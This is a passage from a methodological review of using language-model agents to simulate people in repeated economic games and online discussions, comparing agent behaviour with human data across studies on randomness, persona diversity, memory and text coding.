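Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had suspected that some pupils played without a stable strategy or even at random. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore replaced a share of the agents, 20% in their main example, with players who chose GREEN or BROWN with equal probability.

On the fixed grid, this brought the distribution of individual rates closer to the human one. It also improved the correlation between human and simulated changes from round to round, from 0.28 to 0.47, and raised the share of repeated moves from 58% to 63%, close to the human 64%. But the error in the average over time grew slightly, and the slope after a defection remained inverted. On the fixed uneven network, the distribution moved slightly further from the human one.

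The 20% mixture was one of several that the researchers tried. These are their results for the fixed grid:

| Random players | Distance from people's individual rates | Error in average cooperation per round | Rule error after defecting | Rule error after cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.101 | 0.083 | 0.217 | 0.388 |
| 20% | 0.081 | 0.093 | 0.165 | 0.246 |
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.121 | 0.092 |
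| 90% | 0.119 | 0.110 | 0.163 | 0.027 |

The simulation matches the human distribution most closely when half the players choose at random, but this doesn't show that half of the pupils did so. A group that cooperates at about the agents' usual rate and another that cooperates about 50% of the time can together resemble a broad human distribution without including its steady cooperators or steady defectors.

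In the last column, the decision rule after a cooperative move looks most like people's when 90% of the players ignore their neighbours completely. This is because people who had just cooperated did so again about 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a fair coin. A better score on this measure therefore doesn't show that any individual player has become more like a person.

Random players also changed how the language-model agents behaved. Random players repeat their own moves only half the time, so for the mixed population to repeat moves 63% of the time, the language-model agents' rate must have risen from 58% to about 67%. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues take the mixture as a sign that realistic models need some inconsistent players, and that noise alone does not reproduce people's decision rules. They do not present it as a way to make the model human-like.

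### Why a higher temperature does not create individuals

A common response to uniform agents is to raise the temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. At temperature T, the program raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model answers with one of two words and picks GREEN 10% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the two words have weights of √0.1 and √0.9, so GREEN's share rises to 25%.

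At the higher temperature, every agent cooperates 25% of the time, more than double the previous average. The standard deviation of their individual rates over 51 rounds rises from 0.042 to 0.061, which looks like added variety. But the agents are still identical, so over 5,000 rounds it would shrink to 0.006. Differences between people would not shrink in this way. The researcher may also have made the average less realistic while trying to match the spread.

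When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues drew temperatures at random between 0 and 2, the distribution of cooperation rates stayed much the same. If the model gives one answer nearly all the probability, temperature may not even add noise. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and a language model interpret sentences containing "only" or "even". At temperature 1, the model gave the highest possible rating in every trial with "only", while people's ratings varied.

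*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared models with laboratory experiments in operations management and found that raising the temperature broadened the models' responses and brought their distribution closer to people's. That may be enough for a researcher who only wants to reproduce the distribution of single choices, but such a distribution cannot show that the agents differ from one another as people do.

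Noise can also distort correlations between answers. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) examined how well people's scores on one questionnaire predict their scores on another. For all three models, the simulated correlations moved further from the human ones as the temperature rose above its default. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), temperature changed the answers of individual simulated respondents but hardly affected the overall means and standard deviations.

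Researchers can separate noise from individual differences directly by running the same agent repeatedly in the same situation. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) describes a simulated population of 120 agents with assigned attitudes. The variation in responses across agents combined the model's randomness with differences between the agents. The researchers then gave three fixed agents the same message 20 times each and found that the model's noise was only about half as large as the comparison across agents had suggested. In a repeated game, a researcher can replay one agent's history many times and compare the variation in its answers with the variation between agents.

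### The average persona

Agents given different personas may still behave alike. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that language models tend to act as an "average persona". Training to predict text rewards a model for likely continuations, so common responses crowd out rare ones. In the two-thirds beauty contest, for example, GPT-4 reproduced the human peaks at 33, 50 and 66 but chose the numbers between them much less often than people did.

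Whether this matters depends on the question. As Wu and colleagues note, residential segregation can emerge even in a model where everyone has the same preferences. Other outcomes depend on unusual individuals. In a threshold model like the one the sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced, each person joins a protest once enough others have joined. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts and everyone eventually follows. If all 100 have a threshold of 50, nobody starts, even though the average threshold is almost the same.

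Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their average results with human data, but only nine of those also compared the variance. Most of the nine found less variance in the simulations than among people. Of all 21 studies, nine were about questions that depend heavily on diversity, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of these checked both the average and the variance.

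The same narrowing appears when models portray social groups. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four language models with 3,200 people in the United States. The researchers asked each model to speak from the perspective of one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman, a person with impaired vision or a member of Generation Z, and collected 100 free-text answers per question. On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of people who held that identity. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three.

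When asked what life is like for a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. One human participant wrote about misconceptions over pronouns and who counts as non-binary, and another used both "he" and "they". When GPT-4's temperature was raised to 1.4, its text became incoherent, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

Wang and colleagues also found that for some groups, the models' answers were closer to how outsiders imagined the group than to how members described themselves. This effect was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. It nearly vanished in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to anyone's answer. Giving the model a name common among Black Americans instead of a racial label usually brought its answers closer to those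 of Black participants, though some difference remained.

All four models date from 2023, so the effects may differ in size in current models. The results also concern opinions and descriptions. In an economic game, flattening would mean that members of a group all make nearly the same offer. A researcher can check for it by comparing the spread of offers within each group as well as the differences between groups.

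### Why agents are so alike

All the agents on the grid shared one model and nearly the same prompt, which is enough to explain their uniformity. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues added a line that described the agent as a high-school student, gave its gender, or did both, and saw little change. But these descriptions conveyed little personality, and hundreds of agents shared each one, so the result does not show what a more varied set of personas could do.

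Richer personas have had mixed results. One study that Wu and colleagues reviewed combined real user data, demographics and personality traits, and still found less variance than in the human data. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated social networks, the underlying model explained far more of the variation in comments than the persona did, which also suggests that a shared model limits how different its characters can be. One remedy is to build the population from several models and settings.

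Another possible cause is post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. If raters slightly favour one kind of answer, the model may learn to give it nearly every time. This explanation fits Wang and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially flat. But Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose developers had removed moralising answers from its training data, was also flatter than people, so training on moralising answers is unlikely to be the whole cause. The comparison is inconclusive because Wizard Vicuna had still been trained to follow instructions. A cleaner test would give the same personas to a base model and its instruction-tuned version and measure the spread in both.

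Downes and colleagues argue that models cooperate because they have nothing at stake. They explain the models' uniformity the same way, since people differ partly because their interests conflict. Their pilot divided 540 agents equally among three conditions. In one, agents' reserves could run out. In another, agents drew from the shared store with no lasting consequences. In the third, agents received the basic story without being told what happened to the supplies they took.

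After eight periods, each surviving agent said how much it would take at ten levels of withdrawal by the others, and the researchers used these answers to sort agents into types. In the condition without consequences, 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and every Llama agent belonged to one type, which took less as others took more. In the comparison experiment with humans, about half the participants were conditional cooperators and 30% were free riders. No agent in any condition said it would always take the maximum, as a free rider would.

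Having a reserve changed some agents' plans. When others took little, Llama agents with a reserve planned to take 12.1 units less than those without one, and Nova agents planned to take 8.8 units less. Claude's plans did not change significantly. Nova agents also became more varied. Only 51% remained in the main type, but there were still no free riders. Real consequences in the game were therefore not enough to produce a human-like mix of types.

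Downes and colleagues admit a serious flaw: "The environment contains no commons dilemma." Agents' withdrawals could not affect one another, so agents had nothing to gain by free riding, and its absence is to be expected from the design. The prompt did describe a shared and limited store, so the agents' plans may still show how they respond to such a story, but not how they behave when their interests actually conflict.

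Other features of the pilot also weaken the case. The finding of no free riders covers only 493 agents, because the 47 that went bankrupt never stated a plan. Those 47 had been the most restrained, however, so they were unlikely to be free riders. The human figures come from a public goods game with different incentives. The researchers also equate agents that took less when others took more with human conditional cooperators. This is doubtful, because conditional cooperators match what others do, while these agents compensated for it. If the two are not equivalent, the agents were even less like people than the researchers' comparison suggests.

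The pilot's most important limitation is that every agent in a condition received the same prompt, so its results could reflect either a lack of stakes or simply asking one model the same question 60 times. Evidence from other games favours the simpler explanation. In Seyedin and colleagues' basic public goods game, Qwen Plus contributed nothing, although it had no more at stake than Claude, which gave half its tokens. Free riders appear when researchers change the model, but rarely among copies of one model with one prompt.

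Downes and colleagues suggest a replication in which agents compete for supplies that can run out, and some agents that face no lasting consequences receive varied personas. If the varied personas alone produced free riders, the researchers' explanation would lose much of its support. That explanation also predicts that a human-like mix of types will appear only in models trained on the consequences of their own choices, and none of the pilot's models were trained this way.

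## Comparing how behaviour changes over repeated rounds

In a repeated game, players respond to each other's earlier choices, so a small error in the agents' decision rule can grow from round to round, and simulations that start alike can produce very different results. Researchers therefore need to compare people and agents in every round and check whether both change their behaviour for the same reasons.

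### Why people change during a game

In the public goods game, people's contributions decline over repeated rounds largely because they want to give somewhat less than others do. To separate this preference from changing expectations, Fischbacher and Gächter recorded in one experiment how much each person wanted to contribute, depending on what the others gave. In a repeated game, they also asked people how much they expected the others to give, and used the answers to simulate the decline.

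Suppose everyone gives 10 tokens in the first round. After that, each person expects the others to repeat their last contribution and gives 80% of that amount. Contributions fall to 8 tokens in the second round, 6.4 in the third and 1.3 in the tenth. If people matched what they expected from others, contributions would stay at 10. If they kept expecting 10 tokens in every round, contributions would drop to 8 and stay there. In this example, a long decline requires both that people prefer to give less than they expect from others and that they update their expectations as contributions fall.

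People may also look ahead to the last round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) sets out a formal proof of the backward-induction argument for defecting in every round. The argument depends on cooperation now having no effect on what anyone does later. Among people it often does, because many return favours. A selfish player who expects this has a reason to cooperate for most of the game and stop near the end.

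In the first round, agents have no history to respond to, so behaving like people in that round shows that they start from a similar level, but not how they will react to each other.

### A matching start and a different ending

In Bin Tareaf's public goods games, eight of eleven models matched people in the first round and none did in the last. The table shows contributions as a share of the endowment for four of those eight and for two simple programs that do not use a language model.

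| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Phi-3 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Conditional-cooperator program | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Program that repeats what has paid well | | 0.03 lower than at the start |

Of the eight models that matched people in the first round, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and the eighth, Qwen3-14B, contributed half its tokens in every round. The only model whose contributions fell was Qwen3-32B, which had failed the first-round test because it started too low. Choosing a model by its first-round results would therefore have ruled out the only one that changed in the same direction as people.

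The conditional-cooperator program ends within 0.10 of the human figure, so the game's set-up does not prevent a decline. The program's rule comes from research on how people play this game, so its close match is not a prediction. The other program, which learns only from its own earnings, shows little decline over ten rounds.

The absence of a decline in contributions was also stable. In the ten models whose contributions did not fall, none of the representation changes produced a decline. Design changes produced a decline in three of the ten, in no more than a third of the versions tested.

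In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation declined in three of twelve models. Six of the others had average cooperation rates that rounded to 0.00 or 1.00, so their cooperation could hardly have changed over the rounds.

### When agents can punish each other

Letting players pay to punish others raises contributions in human groups. It lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine SILICA models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by as much as 0.53 of the endowment.

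In the transcripts, most models used the option to punish. The median model did so in 97% of its runs, and median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. Across eleven models, contributions tended to fall more in those that spent more on punishment (rank correlation −0.84). Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents understand punishment but respond to it in the opposite way from people.

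A correlation across models is weak support for that conclusion, because it does not show that any agent gave less after being punished. A researcher could test this by comparing punished and unpunished agents that had previously contributed the same amount. Without punishment, people's contributions end near 0.15, while Gemma-2's end at 0.99 and so have almost no room to rise. This ceiling effect explains why punishment did not help a model like Gemma-2, but not why another model's contributions fell by half the endowment.

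Teo found a smaller effect in the same direction in Qwen2.5 models of six sizes. Punishment raised people's last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20, but lowered the agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the models punished high contributors more than low ones, which would give agents a reason to contribute less. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest drop was in the 3B model, which punished high and low contributors about equally. The program also recorded unreadable punishment decisions as zero, so agents may have tried to punish more often than was recorded.

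### Level-k reasoning

Teo uses level-k reasoning, which classifies players by how many steps ahead they think, to explain why agents' contributions do not decline. In the two-thirds beauty contest, level-0 players ignore the other players and guess 50 on average, and a player at level k guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

| Level | Guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 14.8 |

The human average of about 37 comes from players at different levels. In a repeated game, a player's level may be static (the same throughout) or dynamic (revised as the other players reveal how they play). Teo hypothesises that a language model's level is static, and that the model retrieves it from training according to the type of game rather than working it out from the particular game.

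### Teo's 360 combinations

Teo tested this on one family of models, Qwen2.5, so that differences between developers could not affect the results. The main experiment covered every combination of five settings:

- six sizes, from 0.5B to 32B
- five temperatures, from 0.2 to 1.3
- two levels of numerical precision (four or eight bits for each of the model's parameters)
- base and instruction-tuned versions
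- neutral, cooperative and competitive descriptions of the game

Teo tested 360 combinations (6 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3). In each, 24 groups of four agents played ten rounds of the public goods game. Teo compared the agents with 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, who had played under the same rules.

In a separate test, called the strategy method, Teo told an agent how much each of the other three players would contribute and asked for its own contribution. Repeating this for eleven amounts from 0 to 20 tokens gives a slope, the number of extra tokens the agent contributes for each extra token from the others.

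| | Average change per round, in tokens | Strategy-method slope |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.91 | 0.5–0.7 (conditional cooperators) |
| 0.5B | +0.24 | not reported |
| 1.5B | +0.13 | 0.12–0.23 |
| 3B | +0.19 | not reported |
| 7B | +0.13 | 0.25–0.34 |
| 14B | +0.16 | not reported |
| 32B | +0.15 | 0.47–0.70 |

At these rates, people's contributions fall by about 8 tokens between the first round and the tenth, while the agents' rise by 1 to 2. The agents' averages include base models, extreme temperatures and other settings that few researchers would choose, but no single combination of settings matched the human decline either. The steepest fall among the agents was 0.63 tokens a round, and the few combinations in which contributions fell at all used the 3B model with the competitive description.

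Instruction-tuned models started with higher contributions than base models, larger models settled at lower contributions, and higher temperatures widened the spread of first-round contributions. Precision had no significant effect. The competitive description raised contributions in small models and lowered them in large ones, perhaps because only the large ones responded to its meaning. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between model and human contributions, averaged over the rounds, was between 0.40 and 0.52 at every model size.

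In the beauty contest, Teo reports that larger models generally guessed lower, as expected if they reason more deeply. The evidence is weak because Teo sets aside the 3B and 32B models as exceptions, and the remaining four would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24. The 3B model's guess also depended heavily on precision. It guessed about 0.9 with four bits per parameter and 44.5 with eight.

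The 32B model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, which puts it between levels 0 and 1. But 44.4 is also 100 × (2/3)². No average can exceed 100, so no sensible guess exceeds 66.7, and if everyone knows that, no sensible guess exceeds 44.4. The model may have reasoned two steps down from 100, which is further than its level suggests.

### Do the agents retrieve a fixed level?

The 32B model responds to others' contributions about as strongly as human conditional cooperators do, yet its contributions do not decline. Teo concludes that the model responds suitably to others but does not update how it responds during the game.

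The slope alone cannot support this conclusion, because the decline also depends on how much an agent gives when others give nothing. Suppose an agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 of the others' average. When the others give 10, it also gives 10, and contributions stay there even if it updates its expectations perfectly every round. If it gives 6 tokens plus 0.6 of the average, contributions climb from 10 towards 15. A player who gives only 0.6 of the average would go from 10 to 6 and then to 3.6. The slope is 0.6 in all three cases. An agent that is more generous than people could therefore produce flat or rising contributions while paying close attention to the others.

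A more direct test would put agents in the same round with different invented histories and see whether their contributions differ. Asking the agents what they expect would also help. Teo's appendix includes a prompt for this, but the paper reports no results from it.

Teo's other evidence comes from changing what agents know about when the game will end. In one prompt the game would last ten rounds, while in another it had no fixed end and an 80% chance of continuing after each round.

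When the game's end is uncertain, even a selfish player can earn more by contributing. If all four players contribute all 20 of their tokens, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens a round. A player who keeps everything while the others contribute earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 in that round, but if the others then stop contributing, everyone earns 20 a round from then on. An 80% chance of continuing after each round means four further rounds on average. The player can therefore expect 5 × 32 = 160 tokens from contributing throughout and 44 + 4 × 20 = 124 from keeping everything from now on.

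The instruction-tuned 32B model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the end was uncertain, depending on the temperature. Smaller models and base models gave about the same whether or not the end was uncertain. The game with the uncertain end would be shorter on average (five rounds, counting the first), so the 32B model did not give more just because more rounds lay ahead.

The main prompts never gave the current round number, so agents could tell that the end was near only by counting the rounds in their history. In the last test, Teo therefore added a sentence announcing the final round. The 32B model still gave its usual amount at every temperature but one, and Teo treats the exception as noise. However, the example printed in the paper announces the final round after a history of just two rounds, in a game described as lasting ten, so an agent given that prompt would have reason to doubt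 the announcement.

Teo takes these results to mean that the model distinguishes games with a fixed end from games without one but does not reason about its position within a game. A player would behave in the same way if it realised at the outset that strategic cooperation cannot last in a ten-round game but gave a steady amount anyway out of generosity. It too would give less in the fixed game and would have no reason to stop in the last round.

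Varying the number of rounds or the chance of continuing within each type of game could help distinguish between the two explanations. A model that retrieves one level for all games with a fixed end should give the same amount in a game of two rounds as in a game of fifty. One that retrieves a level for uncertain games should give the same amount whether the chance of continuing is 10% or 90%. Teo's results show that these models' behaviour does not change over repeated rounds as people's does, but the reason will remain unclear until someone runs such a test.

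### The last round in other models

Some stronger models do change their behaviour in the last round. Affonso ran ten-round cooperation games in which the prompt gave the total number of rounds and the full history. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds, and its cooperation rate stayed above 54% until the ninth round, then fell to zero in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate also fell to zero. Teo acknowledges these results and suggests that backward induction may appear only in models more capable than Qwen2.5-32B.

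Full backward induction would predict defection from the first round, so Gemini's play better fits a simpler strategy of cooperating until the last round and then defecting. This is the highest-scoring way to play against tit-for-tat, and it requires only recognising that nobody can retaliate after the last round. Textbooks also describe such games as ending this way, so the model could have remembered the pattern. Qwen3-32B sometimes defected in SILICA's last round even when cooperation always gave a higher payoff, and Gemini would need the same test to help distinguish reasoning from recall.

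Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 56.9% of the time in the tenth. This decline may have nothing to do with the end of the game, though it resembles a human decline that stops early. The model usually copied its opponent's last move, and some of its programmed opponents defected often. If about 60% of them cooperated in the ninth round, copying alone would produce a rate of about 57% in the tenth. None of these models is close to the 10 to 20% cooperation rate that Affonso gives for people in the last round.

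Cooperation among older models can also decline over a whole game. Huynh and colleagues ran a ten-round, three-player public goods game in which each agent either contributed 10 units or kept them. The prompt gave the current round and the total number of rounds. Cooperation by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large began at roughly 40 to 60% and collapsed by the final rounds, which is evidence against a general rule that language models cooperate at a fixed level. The comparison with people is uncertain, though, because the researchers ran each condition only six to ten times and gave agents cooperative or selfish personas, and the selfish agents may have led the others to cooperate less.

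An agent can also play the same way in every round because it ignores the future. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning-trained models in repeated games often calculated the payoff from a single round and defected. Such an agent would appear to have a fixed level of cooperation, even though it recalculated its choice each round.

An agent may mention how long a game is likely to last and still not act on it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) counted how often models referred to the game's likely length when explaining their moves. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini did so in 146 of 148 explanations and OpenAI's model in 3 of 10. In one explanation, OpenAI's model noted the 75% chance and then cooperated to build trust. Even against an opponent that never forgives a defection, cooperation is worthwhile under the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs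 only if the chance of another round is at least 50%, and here it was 25%.

How to interpret steady cooperation depends on what the agents knew about when the game would end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in which average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. The prompt gave the current round but not the total, so the agents could not anticipate the last round. An earlier version of the paper wrongly stated that they knew the maximum length, which would have made the same result look like a failure to plan ahead. Researchers should therefore publish the exact wording of what they tell agents about the end of the game, and compare agents with people who had the same information.

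### How memory can create or hide a trend

When agents are shown the full history of a game, the prompt grows with every round. If cooperation falls, the cause could be what the other players did, the approaching end of the game, or the longer prompt.

*The Memory Curse* tested the effect of the record in games of up to 500 rounds, each with a 99% chance of leading to another. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see and reported that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. These are some of the public goods results:

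| Cooperation when agents see | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5% | 20.0% | 5.2% |

The count of 18 includes some small changes, such as the fall in Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game from 37.8% with two visible rounds to 34.8% with 80. But the larger drops show that a researcher could make cooperation collapse just by giving agents a longer memory.

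To separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. In the trust game, this restored much of the lost cooperation in all five models tested. The agents were therefore reacting to old defections that a shorter memory would have dropped, not just to a long prompt. Removing the instruction to reason also often reduced the loss of cooperation. In one game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of choices when it reasoned first and 100% when it did not.

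A similar effect in a ten-round game could produce a human-like decline for the wrong reason, because an agent with full history has an exact record of every defection, whereas people remember the early rounds imperfectly. A short memory can instead hide a trend. SILICA's agents saw only the last five rounds, so their history stopped growing from the sixth round onwards. Unless the prompt also numbers the rounds, an agent with such a memory cannot tell the seventh round from the tenth and so cannot anticipate the end.

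Researchers can test for both problems by running the same game with several memory lengths and comparing choices in the same round. If agents that remember two rounds behave like agents that remember nine in the tenth round, memory length is unlikely to explain the trend. If only the agents with the longer memory have stopped cooperating, the decline depends on how many rounds the researcher let them remember.

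Ye and colleagues found that the layout of the history had little clear effect on average cooperation over a whole prisoner's dilemma game, but two layouts can have the same average and opposite trends.

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, studied how language-model agents' play changed over time in a game where drivers repeatedly choose a route and each road gets slower as more drivers use it. People who play this game for long enough approach the equilibrium, where no driver can save time by switching routes. The researchers tested eight versions of the history shown to agents. These varied in whether agents saw a full transcript or a summary, whether they saw their earnings or how much better the best route would have been, and whether they saw everyone's choices or only their own.

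Agents switched routes less and came closer to equilibrium with summaries of past rounds instead of transcripts, with information about the best route, and with less information about other drivers. The first change is mainly one of presentation, while the other two change what the agents know. If agents settle down as people do, a researcher can't attribute this to the model alone, because the same agents might have kept switching if given a different version of the history.

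## Checking simulations of debate, social media and crises

In a repeated game, every choice is already a number, and researchers can compare it with the choices of many people who faced the same payoffs. A simulated debate, social network or international crisis usually has no payoff table, and its agents act by writing, so researchers must convert the text into data before they can compare anything. They also have less human data to compare it with, because a real conversation or crisis happens once and can't be rerun to see how else it might have gone.

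Fluent text also makes errors easy to miss. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *DEBATE* from real group discussions. They describe an agent modelled on a person who firmly distrusted news reporting about the government. In the last of three conversations, the person still called the big news organisations biased. The agent, running on Llama-3.1-8B, said it had changed its mind, praised transparency and fact-checkers, and ended at the opposite end of a six-point scale. Its messages are plausible, so the mistake is visible only in comparison with the real person. Taillandier and colleagues use the term "Fluency Fallacy" for this failure to recognise invalid decisions behind well-written explanations.

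### Turning text into data

Coding means assigning each message to a category. In *DEBATE*, gpt-5-mini read each post and placed it on a scale from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree). To see how subjective this task was, two people independently coded 400 messages. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

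The two people agreed 96.8% of the time on whether a message was valid and on topic (kappa 0.89). Those figures imply about 71% agreement by chance, so the raw percentage makes the task look easier than it was. Kappa was 0.81 for opinions. The model's labels matched human labels in about 90% of cases.

Coding errors distort the comparison most when they differ between people and agents. For example, if the coder mistakes an agent's politeness for a moderate opinion, the agents will seem to agree with each other more than they do. An overall accuracy of 90% could hide this, so researchers should check accuracy separately for human and simulated text. Chuang and colleagues had people recode the posts of 20 groups, and the agents' opinions still converged more than the human participants' did. The benchmark also includes private ratings, which people and agents selected directly from the scale,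 so those results do not depend on a coder.

### Holding out real conversations

A researcher can set aside complete conversations or events before writing any prompts, give the agents only what the participants knew at the start, and compare the simulation with what actually happened. Setting aside single messages is not enough, because other messages in the thread repeat or answer them. Events that took place after the model's training data ended are best, because the model did not see them in training.

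Tests should also have the agents respond to their own earlier messages, as they do in a simulation. *DEBATE* includes an easier test, in which an agent sees the real conversation so far and writes only the next message. Errors were consistently larger when agents continued from their own messages.

A simulation can get the content of a discussion right but its speed or structure wrong, so content, speed and structure each need a separate comparison with real discussions and a separate simple baseline. If a baseline without a language model does as well, the language model has added nothing on that measure.

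| | What to compare | A simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Opinions, topics, hostility | Everyone keeps their opening opinion; each user repeats an earlier reply |
| Timing | Gaps between messages, how long a thread lasts | Gaps drawn at random from the user's past activity |
| Network | Who answers whom, how unevenly people take part | Users answer the accounts they answered before |

The main studies of free text have focused on content. *DEBATE*, for instance, fixes the order of speakers, so it cannot support claims about how fast a rumour spreads. Chang and colleagues (2025) examined structure and found that language models generated realistic social networks but exaggerated people's tendency to connect with their own political side.

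Social media data seldom show what people read before they wrote, or what silent readers thought. Chuang and colleagues cite a sample of Reddit users in which the most active 1% wrote 25% of the comments and 27% of users posted only once. A simulation in which every agent speaks equally often will not resemble such a platform, even if the posts are realistic.

### Imitating social-network users

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested how well a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, could write as particular users of X. They collected political posts by members of the US Congress and the German parliament from the first half of 2023, along with ordinary users' replies (17.8 million in English and 185,000 in German). They removed reposts, messages with links and very short messages, then kept only the most active users.

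In one version, the model received a prompt with a politician's name and party and a topic, or with examples of a user's past replies. In the other, the researchers also trained it further on the users' messages. They compared the output with real messages left out of training.

| | English posts | English replies | German posts | German replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording, prompt only | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
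| Overlap in wording, further training | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Distance in meaning, prompt only | 2.02 | 2.01 | 2.53 | 3.86 |
| Distance in meaning, further training | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 2.89 |
| Length relative to real text, prompt only | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.14 | 1.96 |
| Length relative to real text, further training | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.79 |

The overlap score, BLEU, measures how many short sequences of words the two texts share and runs from 0 to 1. The distance in meaning is calculated from numerical representations of the two texts, and lower is better. Further training helped in both languages, but the German replies remained far from the real ones. A researcher who validated the method only in English would have overestimated how accurately it simulates German users.

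The overlap of 0.239 for English replies is surprisingly high, since there are many ways to answer a post. Very active users may repeat stock phrases, so copying one of a user's old replies might score well too. The study did not include that baseline. The posts also date from 2023, so the training data of a model released in 2024 may already have included some of them.

Münker and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was correct about 97% of the time in English and 70% in German. They reported results from the training round that did best on the test data, which makes both figures somewhat optimistic. They also counted every post without a reply as one the user had chosen to ignore, although the user may never have seen it.

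A larger problem for a simulation is that half of the test cases were replies, whereas real users ignore most posts. Suppose a user sees 10,000 posts and replies to 100. At the error rates from the test, the English classifier would predict about 375 replies and the German one about 3,700. Unless the researcher adjusts the classifier to the real reply rate, the simulated network will have far too many replies.

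In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) instead trained a classifier to tell real replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit from replies by nine open-weight models. When the prompt included a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform, compared with the 50% expected if the replies were indistinguishable.

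Replies were no harder to detect when the prompt described the user than when it was bare. Adding ten examples of the user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10 points. Further training had mixed effects and made some base models easier to detect. These results are compatible with those of Münker and colleagues, who measured closeness to one particular reply and compared training with prompting alone, whereas Pagan and colleagues added training to prompts that already contained examples and earlier posts.

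The replies that were hardest to detect were also less similar in meaning to what the user had written. To examine this trade-off, Pagan and colleagues generated 20 replies to each message, then picked the one closest in meaning to the user's real reply and the one that looked most human. On X, the median similarity to the real reply was 0.32 for the first method and 0.17 for the second. The two methods picked the same reply only about 5 to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

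A researcher therefore has to decide whether a simulation needs to reproduce how people write or what they say. Differences in hostility and emotional tone, among others, remained after the prompts had improved. These are a serious problem for a study of online abuse but may matter little in one that uses only each user's position on a tax. The similarity scores also lack a human baseline, since the same person would not write an identical reply to the same post on another day, and nobody has measured how similar the two replies would be.

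### Early evidence of opinion drift

Researchers often simulate debates to study how people influence each other, but the agents may change their opinions because of the model they share. Two early studies, both based largely on GPT-3.5, raised this concern.

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, gave ten agents different personas and different starting opinions on claims known to be true or false, such as the claim that global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a post and another read it and reacted. A second model scored the reactions from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The researchers presented each of 15 topics as a true claim and as a false one.

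| | Average opinion: false claims | Average opinion: true claims | Spread: false claims | Spread: true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| At the end | −1.33 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| At the end, agents told to dismiss opposing information | −0.90 | −0.10 | 1.24 | 1.52 |

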